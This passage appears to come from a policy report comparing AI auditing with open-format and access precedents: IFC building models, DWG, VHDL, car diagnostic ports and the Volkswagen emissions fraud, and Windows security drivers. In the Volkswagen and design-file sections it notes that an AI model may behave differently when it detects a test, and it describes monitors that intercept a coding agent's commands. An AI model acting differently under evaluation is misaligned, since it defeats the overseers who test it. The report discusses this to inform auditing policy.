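- **Can vendors survive beside a hostile platform?** An auditor with many paying customers may still fail if the platform's owner can cut off its access or bundle a rival tool for free. If vendors usually survive this without legal protection, the case for mandates is much weaker.
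- **Is legal access usable?** A right to data is worth little if the data arrives late, lacks explanation or costs too much to process. The customers-first view assumes that a contract can secure better terms, at least for buyers with enough bargaining power.
- **Who pays?** If buyers and insurers pay for audits without being forced to, access may follow by contract. If they don't, somebody has to require audits or fund them, and an auditor paid by the company it inspects may not remain independent.

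## Design software: what open file formats did for outside checking tools

Designers of buildings and computer chips have exchanged files for decades, so there is a long record of how open formats affect outside checking tools. Public clients required IFC, an open format for building models. Competitors reverse-engineered DWG, the format of Autodesk's AutoCAD drawings, though no government required Autodesk to open it. The US Department of Defense required suppliers to describe chips in a language called VHDL, while a privately owned rival, Verilog, prospered without such a requirement.

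### What a building file holds about a door

Many architects now design a building as a three-dimensional model in which every wall, window and door is an object with data attached. Each design program has its own file format, and IFC (Industry Foundation Classes) is a common format for moving models between programs. IFC is very large, with about 800 definitions of objects and relationships and thousands of attributes, according to *Interoperable Validation for IFC Building Models Using Open Standards* (Zhang, Beetz and Weise, 2015).

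A door in an IFC file can carry a great deal of data, but the format makes only two items compulsory.

| Data about the door | Who needs it | Compulsory in IFC? |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Any program that reads the file | Yes |
| Record of who created or changed it | Anyone tracing a change | Yes |
| Shape, location and material | Designers | No |
| Type, price and manufacturer | Whoever buys the doors | No |
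| Whether it is a fire exit | Safety checkers | No |

An IFC file can include a door with no size, position or material and still be valid. The format leaves these details optional because an architect making an early sketch doesn't know who will manufacture the doors, and a strict format would force the architect to make something up. But a client who asks only for a valid IFC file may get one that is useless for checking, so the client also has to specify which optional data it wants.

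### An industry format that public clients kept going

*The IFC Standard* (Laakso and Kiviniemi, 2012) traces IFC to August 1994, when twelve American organisations, including Autodesk, AT&T and Honeywell, began exploring a shared format for models of buildings. An international standard for product data, STEP, was already under way, but people in construction thought it was moving too slowly. The group published the first version of IFC in January 1997, and commercial programs began to support it in 1998. No government had required it, although publicly funded research projects did much of the work.

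The technical argument for a common format is that it reduces the number of translators design programs need. If ten programs exchange models directly, each needs a translator into each of the other nine formats, which makes 90. With a common format, each program needs one translator for writing and one for reading, which makes 20.

Better interoperability could also save money. Laakso and Kiviniemi cite a study for the US standards agency, NIST, which estimated that poor interoperability cost the builders and operators of large American facilities $15.8 billion a year. Most of this cost came from things like entering the same data twice, running duplicate computer systems and waiting for information.

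Even so, IFC struggled. The international consortium behind it had a budget of about $100,000 to $150,000 a year, and contributors it didn't pay did roughly 70% of the technical work. The early certification tests were so simple that programs passed them but couldn't exchange data reliably on real projects. By 2012 the leading programs had supported IFC for more than ten years, but most project teams that shared models still relied on software from the same vendor or from compatible ones.

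Laakso and Kiviniemi describe a vicious circle. Few projects could demonstrate the benefits of sharing models, so few customers asked for IFC. Software companies then gave it a low priority, which kept it unreliable and made the benefits even harder to demonstrate. They also assume that dominant software companies had little business reason to make it easier for customers to leave.

Public clients could break this circle because they buy many buildings and can set the terms. The first three entries below come from Laakso and Kiviniemi, and the rest come from *Global IFC Mandates* (2024), a survey by buildingSMART International, the consortium that maintains the format.

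| Year | Client or government | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Senate Properties, Finland's public property owner | Required designers to deliver models in IFC |
| 2008 | Public building agencies of the US, Denmark, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands | Pledged to support IFC in public construction |
| 2009 | Statsbygg, Norway's public property owner | Accepted only IFC entries in the competition for the National Museum in Oslo, and received 237 |
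| 2018 | Catalonia | Made IFC a main deliverable in public contracts covered by its building-model policy |
| 2023 | Shenzhen, China | Required models in a local version of IFC for new projects above a certain cost and size |
| 2023 | Singapore | Passed a law to support a building-permit system based on IFC |
| 2024 | Spain | Began phasing in IFC for national public contracts above a certain value |

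Laakso and Kiviniemi think that momentum for IFC "might have petered out" without growing demand from public clients. Their judgement is based on one format's history, with no similar format to compare it with, and Kiviniemi had helped write Finland's requirements. The judgement is still convincing, because IFC had little money and few enthusiastic private customers.

The requirements didn't make IFC popular. *Reference study of IFC software support* (Noardo, Krijnen and colleagues, 2021) reports practitioners' accounts that many people exported a model to IFC only when the law required it, when they had to work with another vendor's software, or when they had no alternative. The General Services Administration, which manages US government buildings, requires designers to hand over the file from their own design program as well as an IFC version, which is a sensible precaution because the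 conversion often goes wrong.

### How a checker tests a file

The Dutch government's buildings agency had a rule that any object giving access to a space, such as a door, should have a property called "FireExit". Zhang and colleagues turned this into a test that a computer could run. Their checker goes through the doors in a file one at a time:

1. It finds the door and follows its links to the groups of properties attached to it.
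2. It looks for the group that holds the standard properties of doors.
3. It looks in that group for a property named "FireExit".
4. If the group or the property is missing, it records the door's identifier and creates a report with a camera position, so the designer can open the model and see the door in question.

In logical notation, the rule is:

∀x [Door(x) → ∃y ∃z (HasGroup(x, y) ∧ DoorCommon(y) ∧ Contains(y, z) ∧ FireExit(z))]

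In words, every door x must have a group y of common door properties, and that group must contain a fire-exit property z.

The rule tests whether the property exists, not whether the architect filled it in correctly. Suppose a building has 200 doors, 15 of them lack the property, and the architect has wrongly marked another 5 as fire exits. The checker reports the 15 and passes the 5. Other rules can test a value, such as whether every room has a unique name, but they still depend on what the designer entered. Zhang and colleagues' checker couldn't calculate a wall's height from its shape, so somebody had to enter the height as a property first.

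Writing the rules took more time than running them. A designer can mark an outside wall through a property, its name, a classification code or a drawing layer, so a rule that checks only one of these will miss walls marked another way. Autodesk's Revit, a widely used program for modeling buildings, caused a similar problem by storing a door's type in a different place from the one many clients' rules checked. Architects couldn't fix this, because the software controlled where the data went.

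### The companies and governments that check

The best-known commercial checker comes from Solibri, a Finnish company founded in 1999. Its software tests files against rules and finds clashes, such as a pipe that runs through a beam. Zhang and colleagues describe it as one of the most widely used checkers. It came with ready-made rules for some public clients' manuals, and Solibri was adding rules for other manuals, including the Dutch one, on request.

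A public client that demanded IFC usually also published a manual of what the file should contain, so project teams had both a file to test and a standard to test it against. This is the clearest way the requirements helped a checking business. But Solibri opened eight years before Finland's property agency published its requirements, so they don't explain why the company exists. It sold to builders, architects, engineers and building owners, all of whom save money if they find a mistake before construction starts.

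Solibri checked files in an open format, but its rules were proprietary. Customers could adjust some settings but couldn't move the rules to another checker. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues built an open-source checker that used an open format called mvdXML for its rules. They found writing rules in mvdXML easier than programming, but it still required someone who knew IFC well.

BuildingSMART has since developed a simpler kind of requirement file, the Information Delivery Specification. Clients use it to list the properties they want and the values they will accept, and any compatible checker can then test a model against the list. Solibri once had few competitors in this business, but it now competes with programs such as Simplebim and BIMcollab Zoom. A common requirement file makes entering the market cheaper because a new vendor doesn't have to rewrite every client's manual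 as its own set of rules.

Governments have also begun to check building models themselves. In Singapore, builders of projects above 5,000 square metres have had to submit building models since 2015. The country's newer permit system, CORENET X, moves these projects to a local version of IFC and combines more than 20 approval steps into three. Government agencies review each model together, and the system is designed to include automated checks.

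Shenzhen has gone further with automation. According to buildingSMART International, the city's platform had automatically inspected more than 10,000 models submitted by over 400 new projects by December 2023. The transport agency of New South Wales, Australia, says it wants one format because it then has to maintain only one set of checking rules, whichever software its contractors use.

BuildingSMART promotes IFC, so its survey is better evidence of what governments require than of how well the requirements work. The survey also has no sales figures for checking tools. A team that fears rejection has a reason to buy a checker and test its model before submitting it, which would help vendors. But if the government runs the official test and lets teams check their files beforehand, as Singapore does, private companies may have less to sell.

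### When design programs misread the common format

A checker's results depend on the design program writing the file correctly. In 2019 Noardo and colleagues ran the GeoBIM benchmark, a study of how well software handled IFC. It covered 31 programs, including Revit, Archicad and Solibri's tools. Two research associations for mapping and spatial data funded the study, and volunteers did much of the testing.

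The researchers supplied three real building models: a small two-storey building in Sweden, a medium-sized building in Italy that used a newer version of IFC, and a large tower in Rotterdam. They added simple shapes, some designed to break the format's rules. Volunteers opened the files, answered detailed questions about what they saw, and saved the models back to IFC. The researchers then counted the objects of each type before and after, and the counts should have matched if the common format worked.

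| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the building's geographic location correctly | About 30% of programs |
| Read the data attached to objects satisfactorily | About 80% of programs |
| Opened the small Swedish building | 40 of 43 reports |
| Opened the Italian building | 25 of 43 reports |
| Opened the Rotterdam tower | 20 of 43 reports |
| Saved the Swedish building with every count unchanged | 2 programs |

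Both programs that passed the last test came from one company, ACCA. Among the failures, Archicad saved only the building's signboard in one test, Tekla Structures saved a single beam, and one file from Revit was empty. AutoCAD Architecture merged three storeys into one and lost walls and doors. Revit read its own exported files inconsistently, even though it had produced all three building models.

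Programs also differed in how they handled shapes that broke the rules. Some imported them without a warning, and some repaired them. Repairing a bad file helps the person who wants to open it but hides the fault, and two programs may repair the same file differently. Noardo and colleagues found no clear link between a program's official certification and its performance.

The benchmark has several weaknesses. Many volunteers were beginners with the program they tested, so some failures may have been theirs, though the failures were too common and too varied to blame mainly on inexperience. Counting objects misses changes that leave the totals the same and picks up harmless ones, such as a program adding its own name to the file's history. The results are also old, and the software was already improving at the time. Revit 2018 failed to handle two of the three buildings, while Revit 2019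 gave results for all of them.

A bad export can be worse for a checker than no file at all. If a design program drops a door that lacks the fire-exit property, even by accident, the checker will report no problem because the door isn't in the file. Noardo and colleagues suggest that the design program calculate figures such as each object's volume and surface area and save them in the file. The receiving program would recalculate them from the shapes it had read, and a difference would reveal a translation error. This wouldn't catch an object that the design program had left out entirely.

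Noardo and colleagues blame much of the trouble on the format's complexity and the many ways it lets people store the same thing. They recommend fewer options and stricter rules. This partly supports the critics of mandates, who worry that governments will require something before it works. But most of the failures were in how companies implemented a voluntary industry standard, and the public requirements gave them a reason to improve their implementations.

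### What became of the checking companies

In 2015 Nemetschek, the Munich-based owner of the design programs Allplan, Archicad and Vectorworks, agreed to buy Solibri for €32 million. GfxSpeak's *Nemetschek acquires BIM specialist Solibri for $38 million* reported that Solibri had 35 employees and that several other companies had wanted to buy it. Architosh's *Open BIM Proponent Solibri Gets Acquired by Nemetschek Group* (2015) added that Nemetschek expected to pay about €13 million more, depending on Solibri's growth and profits. That would bring the total to about nine times Solibri's annual revenue.

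Solibri expected revenue of just under €5 million that year, up more than 50% on the year before, and an operating margin above 20%. An outside checking tool could therefore support a business without subsidies. But the business was still small after 16 years, even though Solibri made one of the leading checkers in an industry that was losing billions to poor data exchange. Its sales grew while public requirements were spreading, but the use of building models in general was spreading too, and the sales figures don't separate the two effects.

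Solibri kept its own brand and said that its products would have "a central position" in the group and connect all the group's brands. It no longer met a strict test of independence, because its new owner's programs produce many of the files it checks. This probably matters less than it sounds, because Solibri mostly finds mistakes in architects' buildings, which Nemetschek has no obvious reason to hide. Nemetschek's interests would be different if Solibri discovered that Archicad was exporting faulty files, or if the checker could be made to work better with Archicad than with Revit.

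Autodesk had made a similar purchase eight years earlier. Navisworks, a program from a private company in Sheffield, England, combined models from different design programs so that project teams could review them together. Autodesk (2007) announced in August of that year that it had completed the $26 million purchase and that customers would be able to combine designs from Autodesk and non-Autodesk software. The public building agencies made their joint pledge to support IFC five months later, so Navisworks had become valuable before most of the public requirements existed. This suggests that builders wanted this kind of tool even without those requirements.

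More recently, Nemetschek bought Firmus, whose AI looks for risks in construction drawings. World Construction Network's *Nemetschek acquire Firmus AI* reported that Firmus expected annual recurring revenue in the mid-single-digit millions of euros by 2026, about what Solibri earned in 2015. Firmus's AI works mainly from drawings, which builders already exchange. If AI can check drawings well, some future checkers will have less need for a required format, although drawings leave out much of the data that a building model can hold.

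Design-software groups have clear reasons to buy checking companies. A checker that reads everybody's files is useful to a group that sells several design programs, and the group already has the customers. The format requirements did nothing to prevent the three purchases, and AI testing firms could be bought in the same way. Three cases don't prove that checking companies always end up inside these groups, however, since companies that remain independent don't announce it.

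### DWG, which competitors opened for themselves

Autodesk's DWG was the most important format for two-dimensional drawings, and Autodesk had no legal duty to explain it to competitors. In 1998 a group of software companies formed what became the Open Design Alliance, a non-profit consortium. Its programmers reverse-engineered DWG by studying DWG files until they could read and write them without Autodesk's help. Other companies then built products on the Alliance's software instead of each doing this work alone.

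The approach worked well commercially. OGC, a consortium that sets standards for map data, reported in 2020 that more than 1,000 companies used the Alliance's software, which by then also handled IFC and Revit files. Many of their products were competing drawing programs, such as IntelliCAD, rather than checkers. Still, anyone writing a checker for DWG drawings could start from the same software.

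Working out the DWG format without Autodesk's help was also risky, because Autodesk could change the format or sue. GfxSpeak's *Autodesk joins Open Design Alliance* mentions Autodesk's history of suing the Alliance. In the best-known dispute, Autodesk objected that the Alliance's software imitated a hidden marker that identified DWG files as made by Autodesk's own programs. A company can therefore use trademark law against outsiders who have worked out its format.

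Autodesk joined the Alliance, which it had once sued, in September 2020. Newton (2020), in *Autodesk, Open Design Alliance Bury the Hatchet (Half-Way)*, calls Autodesk the Alliance's "former antagonist" and explains that the two came together over IFC. Autodesk had helped start IFC in 1994, but in *Open Design Alliance Membership* it said that architects had criticised its products and that it needed to support IFC better. It wanted the Alliance's IFC toolkit so that it could improve faster.

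Autodesk eventually responded to customers' complaints, as the customers-first view would predict. But many architects needed IFC because public clients required it, so the complaints were partly a result of government requirements.

A mandate to open DWG would probably have saved the Alliance years of work and some legal bills. Outside tools appeared without one because many companies wanted to sell to AutoCAD's users and could afford to share the cost of decoding the format. These companies could also get DWG files, since AutoCAD's customers kept them on their own computers and could give copies to anyone. Outsiders can't get a copy of an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers, so a closed AI developer can keep inspectors out much more easily than Autodesk could. This doesn't apply to models with openly published weights, which anyone can download and test.

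### VHDL, which the Pentagon required

The US Department of Defense bought electronics that had to last longer than many of the companies that made them. If a supplier closed, the Department needed a description of the chip that another company could use to make a replacement. It therefore sponsored VHDL, a language for describing what a chip does and how its parts connect, and required contractors to supply VHDL descriptions of custom chips.

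Unlike an IFC file, a VHDL description can be run. An engineer loads it into a simulator, feeds in signals and checks whether the right ones come out, before anyone makes the chip. Because the language was open, any company could write a simulator for it. Model Technology was one of the specialists that did, and its ModelSim became widely used. Like Solibri and Navisworks, the company was later bought, in its case by Mentor Graphics, one of the large chip-design software groups.

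Verilog started as the private language of Gateway Design Automation, which also sold the simulator for it. Commercial chip designers liked Verilog and had built libraries of parts in it, so they had little reason to switch to VHDL, which only military customers insisted on. Cadence, a large design-software company, bought Gateway and then opened Verilog to competitors while VHDL was gaining ground. Both languages became formal standards, and the major simulators came to support both.

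The Pentagon's rule gave VHDL simulators some guaranteed users, and competition from VHDL probably encouraged Cadence to open Verilog. That indirect effect may have been as important as the direct one. But chip companies needed simulators anyway, since a mistake in a finished chip is extremely expensive. Verilog's success is good evidence that strong demand can support outside tools without a mandate, provided the owner eventually opens the format.

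### How far a design file resembles an AI model

A building file contains most of what a checking tool needs. If a rule requires a door in every room, the tool can check each room for one. An AI model's file consists mainly of weights, and nobody can tell from reading billions of numbers whether the model will lie to a customer. An open format for weights would let outsiders load the model, but they would still have to run it on a great many inputs and might have to study its internal activity.

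A chip description is a closer comparison to an AI model, because engineers test both by running them. But a chip designer knows what the correct output is. If a circuit should add two numbers, engineers can simulate it and check the sums. An AI model often has no specification that defines the right answer, and it may behave differently when it detects a test.

A record of what an AI agent did is more like a building file, and the door example is a warning to anyone writing rules for such records. A law could require every log to follow a common format and still let developers leave almost every field empty. The Dutch and Norwegian building agencies dealt with the same problem in building files by publishing manuals of required content. Someone would have to publish similar manuals for AI logs, and then test whether developers' systems filled in the fields accurately.

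The biggest difference from AI auditing is who faces inspection. IFC let other programs read files from the software of companies like Autodesk, but Solibri used that access to check building designs. Its customers were designing, constructing or paying for those buildings and wanted to find the mistakes. Autodesk lost nothing when a checker found that an architect had left out a fire door. An AI auditor needs access to the same system it is inspecting, so the faults it finds are the developer's own.

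Two groups inspected the design programs themselves, which is closer to what an AI auditor does. One, buildingSMART, certified software for IFC and had software companies among its founders and main funders. Its certificates turned out to be a poor guide to how well a program worked. The other, the GeoBIM team, relied on research grants and volunteers, and published embarrassing results about Autodesk, Nemetschek's brands and many others.

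## Cars: a required diagnostic port and a fraud it did not reveal

Since the 1996 model year, US rules have required new cars to have a standard socket through which an outside device can read fault records from the car's computers. The system is called OBD-II, for on-board diagnostics. Unlike an IFC file, the socket lets outsiders check the manufacturer's own product. Garages and emissions inspectors have relied on it for decades. But it didn't reveal that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 with software for cheating emissions tests.

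### A common plug and common codes

The requirement began in California, where the state's air pollution regulator, CARB, made cars from the 1994 model year store codes showing the likely area of a fault and have a standard connector for reading them. By 1996 California's OBD-II rules covered all vehicles under 8,500 pounds. The state hoped that inspectors could eventually check the car's computer instead of examining the engine or the tailpipe.

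Federal rules standardised the plug, the codes and the data, using a technical standard for each from SAE, an engineers' association (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The code P0420, for example, points to a weak catalytic converter in a Ford or a Toyota. Outsiders can therefore understand what the data means, which many data-export rules fail to ensure.

From the 1996 model year, the Code of Federal Regulations also required manufacturers to give "any person engaged in the repairing or servicing of motor vehicles" the information needed to use the diagnostic system, including instructions for emissions-related repairs.

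These rules made it much cheaper to build a scan tool, the device that plugs into the port and displays the codes. One tool could read the emissions faults of every brand. But the standard data covered emissions, so tool makers still had to deal with each manufacturer separately for most other systems, such as electronic parking brakes.

### Inspectors and garages as customers

The government then gave the port a guaranteed use. In August 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, ordered every official emissions inspection programme to read the diagnostic systems of 1996 and newer cars. Under the federal test rules, which the compliance firm J. J. Keller reproduces, a car fails if:

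- its connector is missing, inoperable or shows signs of tampering;
- the computer has switched on the dashboard warning light, but the light doesn't work;
- the computer has switched on the light because of one or more trouble codes.

Inspections were slow to start. Most programmes were originally due to begin in January 1998, with no compulsory repairs until 2000. EPA's *Vehicle inspection and maintenance* later gave states options for starting after January 2001, at least five years after the port became standard. Some cars also caused problems by reporting that they weren't ready for the test, and EPA's *Vehicle Emissions On-Board Diagnostics (OBD)* links to a list of affected models.

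Davidson (2026), in *Congress should protect Americans' right to repair their own cars*, says that independent repair accounts for about 70% of American repair and maintenance work and $392 billion in sales and services. Davidson is a congressman sponsoring a repair bill, and the figures don't show how much of this business depends on the port. Drivers were already paying garages to repair their cars long before 1996. The port probably helped garages keep that work as cars filled up with computers, rather than creating a new kind of inspector.

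Drivers usually pay for a scan to find out which part has failed. The carmaker may lose some repair work to an independent garage, but the scan doesn't usually show that the carmaker did anything wrong. Volkswagen's diesels were a test of whether the same port could expose a fault that the manufacturer had introduced on purpose.

### Three diesel cars on California roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

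The researchers couldn't find suitable diesels in West Virginia, according to *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?*, an article in Bloomberg Businessweek. They went to California instead, where diesels were more common and they could use CARB's laboratory. They ran the tests between February and April 2013.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues first plugged a scan tool into each car and found no fault codes. They then fitted a portable analyser to measure the car's exhaust as it moved, and drove five routes covering motorways, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. The Jetta and the Passat went through the official test cycle on rollers in CARB's laboratory.

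The important pollutant was nitrogen oxides, or NOx. The legal limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Check | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan tool | No fault codes | No fault codes | No fault codes |
| NOx in the laboratory | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit | Not tested |
| NOx on the five routes | 15 to 35 times the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit | Within the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

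On the road, the Jetta emitted roughly 0.65 to 1.5 grams per kilometre, or 30 to 70 times as much as the same car in the laboratory. The road tests started with warm engines, so the extra pollution that cold engines usually produce can't explain the difference. The BMW's results on the other four routes also make it unlikely that the analyser was reading too high.

On the long drive, the Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit, but they stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady motorway speed. A team that tested the car only on those stretches could have concluded that it was clean.

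A high reading wasn't proof of fraud either, as the BMW's result on the mountain road shows. Thompson and colleagues didn't accuse anyone of cheating and warned against generalizing from three cars. ICCT (2014) then assembled road measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, though it had to rely on third parties for the European data.

Regulators had the power to demand an explanation. The university's results led the EPA and CARB to investigate, according to the EPA's account reproduced in Biodiesel Magazine's *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device*. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. The cars' software turned the pollution controls on during an emissions test and off in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the EPA figure in Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

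### Why the port didn't reveal it

A diagnostic system reports the faults its maker has programmed it to recognise, such as a broken sensor. Volkswagen designed its software to switch off working pollution controls, so it had no reason to write a trouble code for that. The scan tool correctly read the car's records, which contained nothing about the cheating.

The diagnostic rules applied to these cars, and Volkswagen broke them. CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* lists failure to comply with the diagnostic requirements among 13 violations. Volkswagen therefore had a legal duty to keep proper records, but the investigation that led to these charges began with exhaust measurements.

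AI auditors can likewise read a developer's records or take their own measurements. A log written by the developer's system contains whatever the developer programmed it to record. Auditors who send a model their own questions and save the answers don't need to trust the developer's records.

Independent measurement can fail too. CARB's laboratory measured the exhaust directly, but the Volkswagens passed because their software recognised the test. The road tests worked because they didn't follow the official procedure. CARB later told carmakers it would start using enhanced tests on modern diesel cars. AI evaluators have a similar reason to vary their tests and make them resemble ordinary use.

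The West Virginia team could also obtain the cars, drive them on public roads and attach equipment to the exhaust pipe without asking Volkswagen. Many AI evaluators cannot test a model this independently, because a closed model stays on its developer's servers. A right of access might therefore matter more for AI than it did for diesel exhaust, provided it includes the right to run unexpected tests.

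This case is fairly strong evidence against relying on a port alone. It also undermines the idea that access alone will produce businesses that investigate manufacturers. Scan tools were widely available while Volkswagen was cheating, but people bought them to repair cars. Drivers had little reason to pay for a road test of an apparently healthy engine, since the extra pollution mostly harmed other people. A non-profit paid for the measurements with a single grant of $69,000, so the investigators were independent of Volkswagen but had no paying customers to fund further work.

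### Locks on the diagnostic port

Garages use scan tools to read codes and also to send commands, for example to clear a code, recalibrate a sensor or activate a new part. Carmakers that were worried about tampering began to protect these functions with security gateways, which block a tool's commands until the manufacturer authorises the tool. Automobilwoche, a German trade paper, identifies Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, as one of the first to use them.

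According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, Fiat Chrysler required a garage to register with the company, log in with personal details, buy a subscription for its multi-brand tool and connect the tool to a designated server. Although the port was still standard, access to many of its functions now varied by manufacturer, so a garage that repaired many brands had to deal with each set of rules separately.

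Two large chains, the garage operator ATU and the windscreen repair and replacement company Carglass, challenged the conditions in a Cologne court in 2020. The main question was whether a manufacturer could attach its own conditions to access, and if so which ones (Taylor Wessing, 2023). The court referred the case, C-296/22, to the EU's Court of Justice.

On 5 October 2023 the Court ruled that carmakers can't impose conditions that EU law doesn't provide for. Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice facilitates access to vehicle data* (2023) notes that the judgment covers both reading data from the car and writing data to it. Osborne Clarke's *ECJ decision* (2023) calls the judgment a landmark for competition, though the firm represented the two chains.

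The ruling left the security problem unresolved. Manufacturers must still protect their cars against attack, and Morgan Lewis sees a possible conflict between that duty and open access. Letting someone send commands through the port is riskier than letting them read fault codes, since a bad command could affect how the car behaves. AI auditors who only need to observe a system can justify access more easily than those who want to change its settings.

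AFCAR, an alliance of independent repair and parts businesses, notes that the judgment covers only repair and maintenance. It therefore does not directly help researchers looking for fraud. According to Brunamonti, who writes for the repair trade, AFCAR wanted a separate EU law on vehicle data that would cover other services, but the Commission chose to amend the existing regulation.

ATU and Carglass could afford a three-year legal fight because they had other income. A small company whose only product was a blocked diagnostic tool might have gone out of business before the ruling.

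American garages face similar barriers. In *Closing Shop*, Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) surveyed independent repair shops and found that 88% of mechanics had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked the software. About one in five repairs needed the manufacturer's software, and mechanics spent an estimated 1.25 hours each time buying and downloading it, logging in and waiting. Wiens and colleagues put the national cost at $12 billion a year.

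All three belong to groups that campaign for repair rights, and the national total comes from a model, so it is a rough guide at best. Their figures also imply that independent shops can do about four in five repairs without the manufacturer's software, thirty years after the port became standard. The mandate still works fairly well for ordinary repairs, but it becomes less useful as more of the car's systems require a login.

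### Wireless data and the Massachusetts law

Cars can now bypass the port by sending fault codes and other data to the manufacturer over the mobile network, a technology known as telematics. The manufacturer can then direct the driver to one of its dealers before an independent garage knows anything is wrong.

Massachusetts has tried to close this gap. It had a right-to-repair law by 2013, and in 2014 carmakers agreed nationally with the repair trade to give independent garages the diagnostic and repair information that dealers receive. In November 2020 the state's voters approved a stronger measure, the Data Access Law. *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026) quotes its requirement that cars with telematics have an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform". Access to the diagnostic port would no longer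 require the manufacturer's authorisation.

The requirement applied from the 2022 model year, but only to cars that used telematics. Subaru complied by disabling the telematics in its 2022 models sold in Massachusetts. Drivers lost a feature, and independent garages got no data from it. An equal-access rule for AI could similarly lead a developer to withdraw a monitoring feature rather than share it.

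The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, sued soon after the vote, arguing that federal vehicle safety law overrides the state law. The federal car-safety agency sided with the carmakers in 2023 and then reversed itself, according to a timeline in Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*. In February 2025 a federal judge read the state law narrowly, found no clear conflict with federal law, and dismissed the case.

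The carmakers appealed. At a hearing in February 2026, one judge was "troubled" by parts of the law (Bigelow, 2026, *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*). The court urged both sides to seek a technical solution through mediation, but the state's Attorney General refused, saying her office couldn't amend the statute and mediation would waste time. The court still hadn't ruled in late August 2026, nearly six years after the vote.

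Maine's voters approved a similar law in 2023, and the carmakers are challenging that too. In April 2026 the state created a commission to oversee compliance and gave manufacturers until September 2027 to provide the required platforms. Massachusetts wrote its requirement before anyone had settled how to build a secure platform, so its experience supports some of the critics' warnings about premature mandates. But the carmakers also had a commercial reason to keep the data, so security is unlikely to explain the whole delay.

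### The narrower bill in Congress

A federal law could replace these differing state rules. The REPAIR Act, introduced in February 2025, would have given owners and the garages they choose the same vehicle data that dealers get, including data sent wirelessly. In May 2026 a House committee removed the wireless provisions. The amended bill would write the industry's existing repair agreements into law and let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce them.

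The committee voted 48 to 1 to approve the amended version as part of a larger vehicle bill. The Automotive Service Association's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee Passes Motor Vehicle Modernization Act* reports that the FTC would study restrictions on telematics and repair information and report within four years. NADA, the car dealers' association, had opposed the wireless provisions, arguing that supporters hadn't shown how to provide wireless access safely.

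NADA expected the House to add the vehicle bill to a highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. The full House had not voted on the highway bill by 6 November 2026. Davis (2026) thought a vote was unlikely before the new Congress in January (*Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*). The Democrat likely to lead the House transportation committee wants to use the highway bill as a starting point in 2027, so the repair provisions could return.

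President Trump also signed a "Freedom to Fix" memorandum in June 2026. CollisionWeek's *Trump ‘Freedom to Fix’ Memorandum Directs EPA to Expand Aftermarket Emissions Repair* (2026) reported that both the repair trade and the carmakers claimed it as a win. Two days later, EPA (2026) issued guidance confirming that manufacturers must give owners and independent garages the service information they give their own service centres. The guidance doesn't change the law, and it excludes proprietary software code that the law already protects. Volkswagen hid its cheating in software, so a garage with all the information the guidance covers could still be unable to check the code for a similar fraud.

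## Windows security: independent monitors that depend on a competitor's platform

Independent companies have sold security software for Windows for decades, although Microsoft controls Windows and sells a rival product. These companies are the closest precedent for AI monitors such as Apollo Research's Watcher, which relies on hooks from OpenAI while OpenAI builds a review mode into its own coding agent. Microsoft and the security companies have argued about access since at least 2006.

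### Why security tools run in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the computer's memory, hardware and running programs. Ordinary programs such as web browsers run outside it, in "user mode", where a crash usually stops only that program. Security companies often add their own software to the kernel as drivers. A kernel driver can monitor and block almost anything on the computer, but a mistake in one can crash the whole machine.

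A security tool needs this power because it must stop attacks before they do damage. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows' design, told CIO Dive that Windows can notify a driver when a program starts, and the driver can stop the program before it does anything. Software in user mode is notified only afterwards, which may be too late. Malware can also switch off a security tool more easily when both run at the same level.

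The British security company Sophos has five Windows drivers, which Watkiss, in *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change*, describes in some detail.

| Driver | Main job |
|---|---|
| SophosEL | Starts early, keeps out banned drivers and lets Sophos run protected programs |
| SophosED | Records what programs do, and can pause an action until Sophos allows or blocks it |
| hmpalert | Stops ransomware from encrypting files in bulk |
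| sntp | Filters web traffic and inspects network data |
| SophosZtnaTap | Redirects connections to a company's protected applications |

The SophosED driver works much like Watcher, which intercepts a coding agent's commands before they run. When a program tries to do something suspicious, the driver pauses the action and sends the details to a separate Sophos program, which decides whether the action is safe. The driver then allows or blocks it. For less urgent events, the driver adds a record to a queue and lets the action continue.

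Sophos would need the SophosEL driver even if it could do everything else in user mode, because Windows requires a driver of this kind before a product can register as antivirus software and switch off Microsoft Defender. Some other interfaces that antivirus products need are available only to members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, a programme for security vendors, according to Endpoint Cybersecurity. Microsoft therefore decides which companies may replace Defender.

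### What Microsoft promised in 2009

In 2006 Microsoft was preparing to release Windows Vista, whose 64-bit version had a feature that stopped other companies' software from altering the kernel. Those companies could still add drivers, but some security products had worked by changing the kernel itself. McAfee and Symantec, then two of the biggest antivirus companies, complained that Microsoft had restricted access to Vista to help its own new security service, Windows Live OneCare.

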